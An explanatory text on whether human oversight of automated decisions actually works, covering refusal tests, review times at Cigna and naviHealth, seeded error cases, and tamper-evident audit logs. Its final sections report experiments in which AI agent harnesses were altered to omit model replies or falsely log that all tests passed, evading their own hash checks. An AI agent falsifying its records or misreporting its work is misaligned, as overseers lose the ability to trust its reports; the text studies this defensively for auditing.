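NHTSA studied crashes, so its data omit every time a driver braked soon enough to avoid one and cannot show how often drivers successfully overrode Autopilot. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls on driver attention. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. In a later case, NHTSA (2026) is assessing whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving can detect that poor visibility has degraded its performance and alert the driver in time to respond.

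### Testing whether a refusal would work

A reviewer with permission and plenty of time still cannot refuse if the reject button is broken, and a year of approvals will not reveal the fault. Staff can test directly whether rejection works by putting a dummy recommendation in the queue, with a notice addressed to the agency itself. A reviewer rejects it under an ordinary login, and somebody checks that the mailing system did not send the notice. The test has to extend to the mail room, because a test that ended at the review screen would have passed in case 4472.

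In this kind of test, the reviewer can know in advance which case is the dummy, unlike in a seeded case, which checks whether reviewers notice a wrong output. An agency can combine the two. The EDPS checklist recommends recording how quickly and accurately operators respond to simulated anomalies.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how often to test. It makes these assumptions:

- Failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per day.
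- A failure stays hidden until the next test, and reviewers' ordinary work does not reveal it.
- Every test detects any failure, and staff repair it immediately.

Under these assumptions, the chance that the function is broken *t* days after a passed test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. If the agency tests every *T* days, the chance rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, so it averages about λT/2. With one failure per 1,000 days and a test every 90 days, the average is about 0.001 × 90 / 2, or 4.5%. Monthly tests would reduce it to 1.5%.

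These assumptions favour the agency. They include a constant failure rate, but a reject button is most likely to stop working after an update, a reorganisation or a change of permissions. A test after each such change is probably worth more than another scheduled test. The failure rate is also hard to know, and passing four quarterly tests is not enough to support the 4.5% figure. Even if failures occur at a constant rate, an agency needs about 3,000 days without one, more than eight years, to rule out a rate above one per 1,000 days with 95% confidence.

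Tests before and after a particular day can give better evidence than an average of whether the stop function worked that day. Suppose the function passed on 1 March and again on 30 May, and case 4471 fell in April. If, between those dates, nobody repaired or otherwise changed the software, the permissions or the connections, and if this kind of fault lasts until somebody repairs it, then the function was working in April, because a fault at that time would have made the second test fail. This argument depends on the agency's list of changes being complete, since an unrecorded fault followed by an unrecorded repair would leave the same two passes.

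A single test can miss intermittent faults. The connection might time out only when the mailing system is busy just before 18:00, so a test with a dummy notice on a quiet morning would always pass. Permissions can also differ between accounts, so a pass under one reviewer's login is weak evidence that the test would pass under a colleague's.

If the May test had failed, nobody could tell whether a refusal would have worked in case 4471 unless the agency could date the cause of the failure. A cause logged in February would be inconsistent with the March test, which passed. But if the log showed that an administrator disconnected the mailing system two days before the case, it would establish that a refusal would not have worked.

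### The affected person's route

The person affected by a decision also needs enough time to refuse it and a working way to do so. The recipient of a benefits notice cannot respond until the letter arrives, so an agency that counts from the date of posting will overstate the time available. If the letter takes three days to arrive and the agency sets the next round of payments five days after posting, the recipient has two days to reach somebody who can keep the payments going, or one day if the telephone line is closed on the other.

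Auditors test this route by using it as a member of the public would. They did so in New York City, where Local Law 144 regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers must commission a yearly bias audit of each tool, publish a summary, and notify candidates that they use the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must also tell candidates that they can opt out by requesting an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation. If an employer breaks these rules, a candidate can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, for example through the 311 hotline. The hotline may be the only recourse for a candidate whose employer never sent the notice, although it does not itself provide a human decision about the job application.

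In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors made test calls to 311 about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of them went astray and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, and that staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. (Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits.)

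DLA Piper does not give the number of calls, so the 75% is a poor basis for estimating how many real callers got lost. It is much better evidence on the narrower question of whether the route worked, because each stray call is a case in which somebody tried the route and failed. The department's own complaint files could not have shown this, because the missing calls never reached the department.

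The test calls also change how much anyone can infer from a low number of complaints. The department had received very few about hiring tools, and National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that it had not checked whether the hotline was passing them on. In its response to the audit, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the low number is equally consistent with employers obeying the law and with the hotline failing to pass complaints on.

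Other evidence from the audit makes the department's reading harder to accept. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. The auditors' findings mostly concerned the bias audits and their publication, so they don't show that employers ignored candidates who asked to opt out.

The department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full, and promised to clarify its instructions and track complaints from the first call. It declined to research why so few people complain. Repeating the test calls would be a cheap way to check whether the hotline now works, but would not explain the silence of people who never learned that they could call.

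## What do review times and refusal rates reveal?

Reviewers who almost never reject anything may have good software, or they may have stopped checking its outputs. To find out which, people usually look at how long each review took and at the *refusal rate*, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers reject or change. Many sources call this the override rate. Most case systems can produce both figures.

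### What a very short review proves

*Rubber-stamping* means approving an output without considering it. A short review time can be strong evidence of this, because a reviewer who spent less than the minimum time needed to read a file did not read it. If the file in case 4471 was four pages long, the twelve-second review time would disprove any claim that the reviewer read it.

This holds only if the twelve seconds were the whole review. The reviewer might have read the file earlier in another program, or discussed it with a colleague before opening the approval screen. An investigator therefore needs to know which events start and stop the timer.

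Even a genuine twelve-second review doesn't show that the software's decision was wrong or that the reviewer had no time to refuse it. The time available depends on the queue and the staff rota.

Short review times can expose rubber-stamping, but a long review proves less, because the reviewer may have left the screen open over lunch. Even someone who reads every page may approve a wrong recommendation after ten careful minutes because of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated output over other evidence. Review times are nearly useless for detecting this bias.

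### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The best-known review time comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx, which compares each claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for a given diagnosis. If the claim doesn't match, a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, signs the denial. According to internal documents, the medical directors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that fifty denials took ten seconds.

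With an average review time of 1.2 seconds, only a small share of the claims could have been reviewed carefully. At that average, 300,000 reviews add up to 100 hours. Even if the directors had spent no time on most claims, they could have spent a full minute on only 6,000 of them, or 2%. So if the average is right, at least 98% of the claims got less than a minute.

Cigna allowed much more time for prior authorisations, which are decisions on whether to approve care in advance. A later ProPublica report, which the doctors' group PNHP republished, found that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for each one. One interviewee recalled medical directors complaining that they could not do those cases well in that time.

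The workload also bears on whether the directors could have refused. One of them denied 121,000 PxDx claims in two months. At 30 seconds each, that would have taken about 1,000 hours, roughly what three people work in two months. The director could have examined any one claim but did not have time to examine them all.

In 2023 Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said that PxDx reviews happen after treatment, so they never deny anyone care. It rejected the suggestion that its doctors turned down claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

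Cigna has since given a fuller account in court. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit over PxDx. In it, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. This is a much smaller task than reading a patient's file, so four minutes is probably the wrong comparison. But 1.2 seconds is too short even for the task Cigna describes, and the company gives no figure of its own.

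Neither account includes a refusal rate. ProPublica saw a spreadsheet that listed the number of cases each director handled, and former Cigna doctors took those cases to be denials. If directors could disagree with PxDx, Cigna's best evidence would be a list of the claims that PxDx flagged and a director decided to pay.

### The Cigna lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let some of the patients pursue claims that Cigna breached its duty to members of its health plans and that it broke California's unfair competition law.

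The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because its doctors used the system. The court held that the promise could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also doubted that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request could oversee the algorithm. But courts assume at this stage that a plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court did not determine how long the reviews took.

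Three of the six patients lost the right to pursue those two claims because of a missing record. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces its own letter, and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients believed that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but offered no evidence. The court accepted that Cigna had not used PxDx to review their claims. That conclusion depends on Cigna having always sent the letter, which the patients had little means of checking.

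Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a request for more time, listed only two plaintiffs. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026). A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Candidates whom nobody looked at

Cigna's average review time was low enough to be suspicious by itself. A more ordinary average can hide the same problem if reviewers read some files carefully and skip the rest. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes this pattern in recruitment. The regulator spoke to employers who use automated hiring tools and compared their accounts with evidence of how they used the tools.

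Many of these tools score each candidate on how well they fit the job. Most employers said the score only supported a human decision, because hiring managers had to review the scores and choose who went through. The evidence indicated that the tools were making decisions alone. The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom. It uses words such as "most" and "frequently" rather than giving counts, so this shows that the problem exists but not how common it is among UK employers. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment workers by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

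In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but reviews the green candidates first and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as fully automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them. A green candidate for the same job may get a proper human decision.

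Suppose the manager spends ten minutes on each of 10 green candidates and four seconds on each of 90 red ones. The average review time is about 64 seconds, which sounds like a quick but real review, but no candidate's review took close to that time. An employer that wants to show that people made its decisions should therefore report review times separately for each score, along with whether the manager opened the candidate's answers.

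### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

If reviewers agree with a system nearly every time, their managers may have required them to. The clearest reported example involves nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a patient who has left hospital with about six million others in a database, and estimates how many days of care the patient will need, for example in a nursing home.

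The health news site STAT obtained internal documents about the tool. According to an Ars Technica article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, naviHealth told its case managers in 2022 to keep patients' nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. Staff who missed the target could be disciplined or fired, and one former case manager said naviHealth had fired her partly for missing it.

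For a stay of 16.6 days, 3% is about twelve hours and 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgment. If it applied to the average of a caseload, a case manager could let one patient stay longer by sending others home early. With 50 such patients, 1% is about eight days in total, so one patient who needed two more weeks would exceed the allowance.

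UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. It told Healthcare Dive that those decisions rest on the terms of the member's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" and help plan a patient's discharge.

STAT obtained records about one patient that are hard to reconcile with this. Its reporters, Ross and Herman, found that a naviHealth medical director had cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that the patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. Two days later, her insurer, a different company that had hired naviHealth, refused to pay. The director may also have had other grounds, but the estimate was evidently part of the argument about coverage.

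Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used nH Predict to end coverage wrongly, without reasonable standards for evaluating individual claims. In February 2025 a judge let the breach-of-contract claims continue, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers. The judge held that federal law did not block a claim that UnitedHealth had broken its own promises about how it would decide coverage.

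In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, who oversees the company's use of AI, and whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court refused requests for financial data and for documents about naviHealth employees' incentives to use the tool, but HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the order covers the cost savings behind the purchase of naviHealth. The incentive documents would have been some of the best evidence on whether case managers were free to depart from the tool's estimate. The court has not yet ruled on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

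### Why a refusal rate is ambiguous

Even where nobody sets a target, a refusal rate mixes together the quality of the software and the quality of the review. Three quantities determine it:

- *p*, the share of the software's outputs that are wrong
- *d*, the *catch rate*, or the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject by mistake

Reviewers reject a fraction *d* of the wrong outputs, which contributes *pd* to the rate. They also reject a fraction *f* of the correct ones, which make up 1 − *p* of the total. So:

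*refusal rate = pd + (1 − p)f*

Only the left-hand side is in the agency's records, and many combinations of *p*, *d* and *f* give the same result. Here are three that produce a refusal rate of 2%:

| Situation | Wrong outputs (*p*) | Catch rate (*d*) | Correct outputs rejected (*f*) | Wrong outputs approved, per 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 2.1% | 95% | 0% | 1 |
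| Poor software, careless reviewers | 20% | 10% | 0% | 180 |
| Reviewers who reject at random | 10% | 2% | 2% | 98 |

In the benefits agency, the first two rows differ by 179 people in every thousand who wrongly lose their benefits, but no monthly report of refusal rates would show this difference. High refusal rates are also ambiguous, because reviewers who reject 30% of outputs may be catching bad software's errors or overruling good software.

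A refusal rate is still useful, because if reviewers reject some outputs and the rejections take effect, at least some reviewers could refuse. Sudden changes in the rate are also informative when an investigator can date them. If refusals halve in the week after a manager criticises them, and nobody has updated the software, the criticism is the more likely explanation.

Appeals are an unreliable way to estimate *p* because people appeal only some decisions. The "90% error rate" for nH Predict that has spread on social media has this weakness. As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, the lawsuit alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals, of which 18 succeeded, and 9,980 denials that nobody has tested. If a successful appeal means that the denial was wrong, the share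 of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

When more people appeal, the range of possible values for the share of wrong denials narrows. The same article reports that in 2023 the private plans in Medicare denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval, that patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. This suggests that at least about a tenth of all the denials were wrong, though the share could be lower because an appeal can succeed on new information that the first reviewer never had.

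Failed appeals are also weak evidence that the first decision was right. ProPublica's investigation described a patient whose claim for a $350 vitamin D test was denied by Cigna. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

### Planting wrong cases

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is with seeded cases, which are deliberately wrong outputs placed among real ones. For example, the agency's testers might take an old file, count one payslip twice, and put the resulting recommendation in the queue.

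Suppose they plant 30 cases. We would expect the careful reviewers in the first row of the table to reject 28 or 29 of them, and the careless ones in the second row to reject about three. That difference is enough to tell the two groups apart, even though they have the same refusal rate on real cases.

If reviewers reject none of the 30, the testers can say with 95% confidence that reviewers catch fewer than about 10% of such errors. With a catch rate of *d*, the chance of missing one case is 1 − *d*, so the chance of missing all 30 is (1 − *d*)³⁰. This chance is 5% when *d* is 9.5%, and lower for any higher catch rate. By the same reasoning, if reviewers reject all 30, the catch rate is above about 90%. Results in between are less precise. With 15 rejections, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%.

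A team might miss all 30 planted cases but reject 2% of real ones. If all its rejections are correct, *p* must be at least 2% divided by 9.5%, so more than a fifth of the software's outputs are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, as the agency might insist, correct rejections account for less than half a percentage point of the refusal rate, and about three-quarters of the team's rejections must be mistakes.

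Planted cases are a fair test only if they resemble real errors and reviewers cannot tell which cases are planted. Reviewers who catch a double-counted payslip might still miss a case where the software applied the wrong rule. Planting many cases at once also makes errors more common than usual, which may make reviewers more alert. A team's catch rate is an average, so one careful reviewer's results can offset those of a colleague who approves everything.

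An agency cannot rely on a catch rate taken from research on other reviewers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) review what is known about human oversight of AI and conclude that such oversight can easily fail. People miss inaccurate outputs or intervene ineffectively, and can add their own errors and biases. But the paper also says that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, and that whether people detect errors depends on how detectable the errors are and how capable the overseers are. A benefits agency can therefore learn very little about its caseworkers from a catch rate for radiologists checking scans.

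Like a short review, a low catch rate shows what reviewers did, not what they could have done. Seeding can help here too if testers vary the conditions. They might plant similar cases on ordinary afternoons, when each file gets about a minute, and on days when each gets six minutes. If reviewers catch 10% with one minute and 80% with six, the workload kept them from refusing. If they catch 10% in both settings, more time would not have helped, and the cause may be poor information, poor training or a habit of trusting the software.

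### Gaming, harm and privacy

Reviewers who know they are being measured can change the measurements without changing how they review. They can meet a minimum review time by opening a file and waiting. An investigator may notice this if nearly every review lasts just over the minimum, and can also check which documents the reviewer opened. But a reviewer can open documents without reading them, so extra logging makes pretending more work without preventing it. Seeded cases are harder to game because they test whether the reviewer noticed a planted error.

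A quota for refusals would be worse than a minimum review time. Suppose the careful reviewers in the table, who correctly reject about 20 of every 1,000 outputs, had to reject 50. They already catch nearly all the errors, so almost all of the 30 extra rejections would be of correct outputs. Rejecting a correct recommendation to end benefits mostly costs the agency money, while rejecting a correct recommendation to award them leaves an eligible person without support. The nH Predict targets were in effect a quota for agreement, so the resulting agreement is weak evidence that the estimates were right.

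A more serious risk of seeding is that a planted error escapes and somebody loses a benefit because of a test. Careless reviewers will approve most of the planted cases, so the agency cannot rely on them to stop the notices. It is safest to invent the recipients and put the agency's own address on the letters. The mailing system should also have a list of the planted cases and block their notices, and somebody should test that block before the first case goes into the queue. Invented people can be easy to spot, though, especially if the caseworker can look them up in another database. Planted cases also take time from real ones. At six minutes each, 30 of them take three hours to review.

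Where the risk is too great, an agency can instead have a second person recheck a random sample of approved cases. In the second row of the table, reviewers approve 980 of every 1,000 outputs, and 180 of those are wrong, so about 18% of the sampled approvals would be wrong. Together with a check of the rejections, this gives estimates of both *p* and *d* without planting anything. The agency can also correct the mistakes it finds, although by then some people may have gone without money for weeks. The second person has to be independent and see the full file. Otherwise the recheck may repeat the first reviewer's mistake, as happened with the vitamin D test.

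The remaining burden falls on the reviewers, whose managers can use records of every click to judge them by speed. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, and much the same data later became the evidence that the reviews were too fast. An agency can reduce the intrusion by telling staff that it plants test cases, without saying which, and by reporting catch rates only for whole teams. It could also restrict access to individual review times unless somebody disputes a decision. Deleting those times would protect reviewers better, but the agency could not then tell the recipient in case 4471 that the review had taken twelve seconds.

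## When can the log itself be trusted?

The twelve-second review in case 4471 is evidence only if 14:10:05 and 14:10:17 are the times the system originally recorded. An administrator who could edit the log might turn twelve seconds into twelve minutes, or a refusal into an approval. Engineers have good methods for exposing such edits, but those methods don't reveal an entry that was false from the start or an event that nobody recorded.

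### Altering a refusal in a three-entry log

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the fingerprint of the whole entry before it. Here is part of the log for case 4472, with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones:

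| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:19:05, output shown, 4472 | none |
| 2 | 14:22:40, reject, 4472 | 7c1e |
| 3 | 14:22:41, cancellation sent, 4472 | a94f |

Suppose an administrator later changes "reject" to "approve" in entry 2. Anyone who recomputes that entry's fingerprint gets a different result, say 03d8, while entry 3 still contains a94f. The mismatch shows that somebody has tampered with the log.

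The administrator can hide the change by writing 03d8 into entry 3. In a longer log they would have to recompute every later link, but a program can do this quickly and without any secret. The last entry is even easier to change, because no later entry holds its fingerprint. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, calls it the most attractive target in the file, because it usually holds the final verdict.

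The logging system adds a *digital signature* to each entry using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An administrator without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered entry. But if the agency holds the key, it can sign a false version.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, offered a partial answer for a machine that an intruder might take over. The logging machine starts with a secret key, and a trusted machine elsewhere has a copy. After each entry, the logging machine hashes its key to get the next one and erases the old one. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an intruder who takes over at 15:00 cannot recover the key that protected the entry from 14:22:40, and cannot forge a replacement. The intruder can delete old entries, but the trusted machine will notice at the next contact. (The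 design uses a shared-key code instead of a signature, and builds on hash chains from earlier work.)

An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, acknowledges that nothing can protect entries made after an intruder takes over the machine, because the machine will then write whatever the intruder wants. In an email that Travis H. quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey later wrote that such logs work only if the logging machine is "honest" when it writes them. An agency that wants to deceive an auditor controls the machine from the first entry, so it can write false entries from the start.

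### Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

To check one old entry in a hash chain, an auditor must check every link from that entry to the end. A *Merkle tree* makes this quicker by combining fingerprints in pairs. For the log above, the system would compute a fingerprint for each entry (F1, F2 and F3), combine F1 and F2 into F12, and combine F12 and F3 into a single fingerprint called the *root*.

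An auditor who holds the root can check the refusal with only entry 2, F1 and F3. The auditor computes F2 from the entry, combines it with F1 and then with F3, and compares the result with the root. If somebody has changed "reject" to "approve" in the entry, the result will differ from the root.

The best-known use of Merkle trees in audit logs comes from Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), though the trees themselves are older. They estimated that proving one entry is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, while their tree did it with 3 KB. Their design can also prove that today's log still contains everything in last week's, unchanged. Without that proof, an organisation could replace its old log with a rewritten one that has a valid root.

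These proofs require the auditor to have a root that the agency cannot change. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a root, or of the last fingerprint in a chain, kept by someone outside the organisation. Suppose an outside auditor receives one at 15:00. An administrator who alters the refusal at 16:00 can rebuild the log, but its fingerprint for 15:00 will no longer match the auditor's copy. The auditor could not detect a change made at 14:50 from this checkpoint, because it would have been taken from the altered log.

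Checkpoints can also expose deletions. If somebody cuts the newest entries off a hash chain, the shorter chain still verifies. Zhou (2026) tested this in *CATP*, a system that records what AI coding agents have permission to do, using a log of 600 entries with an outside checkpoint at entry 400. The checkpoint exposed a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550. An agency that sends out one checkpoint a day could therefore lose most of a day's entries without anyone noticing.

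Some systems have the chain but no outside checkpoint. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens AI agents' genome designs for biosecurity risks. In the current release, one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. According to the paper, the chain can therefore detect accidents and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by the administrator. The release lets users send checkpoints elsewhere, but users must find someone to store them.

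Whoever keeps the checkpoints should have no stake in the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's cloud service, which issues fingerprints of its customers' logs. These help a customer in most disputes, but not in one with Amazon. Somebody also has to use the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach count a log as tamper-evident only if somebody audits it, and they want auditors to compare the roots they have received, in case the organisation has shown different versions of its log to different people.

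### A perfect copy of a false entry

Crosby and Wallach accept that whoever adds entries to a log can add garbage. Their design guarantees only that nobody can later hide or change an entry undetected. If a colleague used the reviewer's login to approve case 4471, a chain, a signature, a tree and a checkpoint would all preserve the wrong name.

Zhou found that a valid signature can cover a misleading record. His system issues signed receipts for entries in its log. He made receipts that had valid signatures but disagreed with the log about one field, such as the decision or the time. The checking program accepted five of these because it didn't compare the fields that differed, and rejected all five after he added the comparisons.

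The other problem is that a record can lose information before it is signed. For one coding agent, the software joined the parts of a command with spaces before recording it. Two artificial test commands with different effects therefore produced identical records and fingerprints, and no check of the log could tell them apart.

### Who sets the clock?

A hash chain fixes the order of the entries in one log, but the times come from the machine's own clock, which an administrator can usually change. *Trusted timestamping* uses an outside clock. The agency sends an entry's fingerprint, but not the entry itself, to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the fingerprint and time together, and sends them back.

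If the authority stamps the refusal in case 4472 at 14:30, the entry existed by 14:30. The stamp does not prove that the reviewer clicked "reject" at 14:22:40, because the agency could have written the entry at 14:29 and typed in an earlier time. The log can also include the authority's previous stamp, and an entry chained after a stamp from 14:20 cannot have been written before 14:20. Stamping the log every ten minutes therefore establishes when each entry was written to within ten minutes, provided that the authority's clock is right.

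Comparing two systems is harder. Suppose the case system logs a refusal at 10:00:10 and the mailing system logs that it sent the notice at 10:00:25. The refusal seems to have come fifteen seconds earlier. But suppose the two clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction, and let *e* be the number of seconds by which the mailing clock is ahead:

*true gap = 15 − e, where e is between −30 and +30*

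The reviewer may therefore have refused anywhere from 45 seconds before the notice went out to 15 seconds after it. Even if nobody has altered either log, we can't tell from them whether the refusal came first.

Times recorded by two clocks show which event came first only if they are further apart than the clocks could differ. Here that means more than 30 seconds. If each clock could instead be 30 seconds off the true time, the two could differ by a minute, and the recorded times would have to be more than a minute apart.

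A log of clock comparisons may show whether the refusal or the notice came first. If the mailing clock was four seconds ahead that morning and had not drifted since, the true gap was eleven seconds and the refusal came first. A method that does not depend on clocks is better still. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines exchange their latest fingerprints and enter them in each other's logs, which makes the logs harder to rewrite and also helps establish the order of events. If the mailing system's log has a fingerprint that covers the refusal, followed by the entry for sending the notice, the refusal came first, because nobody can take the fingerprint of an entry that does not exist yet. This assumes the mailing system logs each notice as it sends it.

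Clock error is less of a problem for the twelve-second review. Both times came from the same clock, so a clock that was five minutes slow would still give twelve seconds, unless somebody reset it between the two readings. An error of half a minute makes little difference to an intervention window of 230 minutes, but it would make a comparison between two separate clocks useless for a driver with 5.9 seconds to react.

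### Why a signed log cannot prove that it is complete

Zhao and colleagues prove that certain records can never support certain claims, however carefully somebody examines them. Their argument also applies to refusals. Take the claim that the agency stopped the notice every time a reviewer rejected a recommendation in March. The auditor has only the agency's log, which is signed and chained and has regular checkpoints. It lists 40 rejections and 40 cancelled notices. Two histories fit this log:

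- Reviewers rejected 40 recommendations, and the agency stopped all 40 notices. The claim is true.
- All of that happened, but a reviewer also rejected a 41st recommendation, and its notice went out anyway. The agency never logged the case. The claim is false.

The auditor would see the same log in both histories and so must reach the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first. Zhao and colleagues call a rule *sound* if it never gives either of those verdicts wrongly, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" here.

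No sound rule can return "supported", however many entries the log has, if the audited party could always have left out a violation without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. Signatures and checkpoints don't help because they cover only the entries that the agency submitted, so leaving out the 41st case changes neither. In the paper's example, an AI agent's signed log verifies but lists three emails, while the mail gateway recorded four from the same account.

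The proof assumes that the audited party can leave actions out of its log but never records one it did not take. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record what passes through them, that the audited party cannot alter or forge their records, and that an approval recorded under somebody's account came from that person. Real offices break some of these assumptions, for example when staff share logins. These violations make support even harder to reach for an agency that has only its own log, because more kinds of error allow more possible histories. They also make the other verdicts less reliable, since a contractor's faulty list could make a good agency look bad.

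A single exception can still contradict the claim, as with the March terminations earlier. For example, the agency's log might show that a recommendation was rejected, while an authentic letter sent the next day carries it out. Every history consistent with the records includes both the rejection and the letter, so the claim is false no matter what else is missing.

The result is mathematically slight because the assumption that an omission would leave no trace already contains most of the conclusion. It is still useful because it gives auditors a precise question to ask about any log: which record outside the agency's control would look different if the agency had left something out?

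The three verdicts also don't account for probability. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave out sampling, which auditors often use. If an auditor picks 50 letters at random from the postal company's list and finds all 50 in the agency's log, the log could still be missing some, but the auditor could say with 95% confidence that it is missing fewer than about 6% of the letters on that list. That may satisfy a regulator, but a recipient still wouldn't know whether their own letter was missing.

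### A test with a second log

The software that passes messages between an AI agent's model and its tools, called the *harness*, usually writes the only log of what the agent did. *Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) cited by Zhao and colleagues, reports an experiment on the harness in which a hash chain over the system's own log detected none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the system detected all 28.

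The researchers modified the harness of aider, a coding tool, so that it falsified its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, saying that all the software tests had passed. In all 28 runs, the harness's own hash chain passed verification, but the outside log, which recorded the messages between the harness and the model, revealed the falsification.

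Zhao and colleagues report the numbers correctly, but the zero was inevitable because the harness falsified its log before hashing it. The chain had nothing to detect and would have verified in any number of runs. The 28 out of 28 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers knew what they had falsified, and Dai and colleagues describe this as their easiest test.

Their harder tests are better evidence for keeping a second log. In one, they fixed the rules for comparing the logs before the records existed. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and reported no false additions in 84 unaltered records. In another test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. The researchers reduced the 37 to one by adding exceptions for text that the harnesses normally write, but they wrote some exceptions after seeing the records. An agency that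 starts comparing two logs should expect many innocent mismatches at first.

The second log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool request at a time. If the model sends several at once, the harness refuses the reply and prompts the model again, without saving the reply or the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked requests that the model had made, for this or a similar reason. Those records contained no false entries and no sign that anything was missing. These refusals were automatic, but a case system that discards a reviewer's failed click on "reject" would also leave a record with no visible gap.

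Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second one. Dai and colleagues had three volunteers check each record for alterations. By majority vote, the volunteers recognised 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. The best AI reader recognised about half of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered ones.

An outside log doesn't catch everything either. In one experiment, the harness wrote a false test result in its own log and gave the model the same result, so the outside log of their messages also contained it. A separate record of whether each program had succeeded or failed exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The outside log's fingerprints also left out the time of each entry, so somebody with full control of the database could have changed the times without breaking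 the chain. Because the operator ran the outside log, the researchers compared it with the AI provider's own copies of 708 calls to the model, and all of them matched.

### Comparing two lists in both directions

The agency could use the postal company's list of letters as its second log. Comparing the two lists is called *reconciliation*. Here are four invented cases:

| Case | Agency's log | Postal company's list |
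|---|---|---|
| 4480 | Sent | Accepted |
| 4481 | Sent | No entry |
| 4482 | Cancelled | Accepted |
| 4483 | No entry | Accepted |

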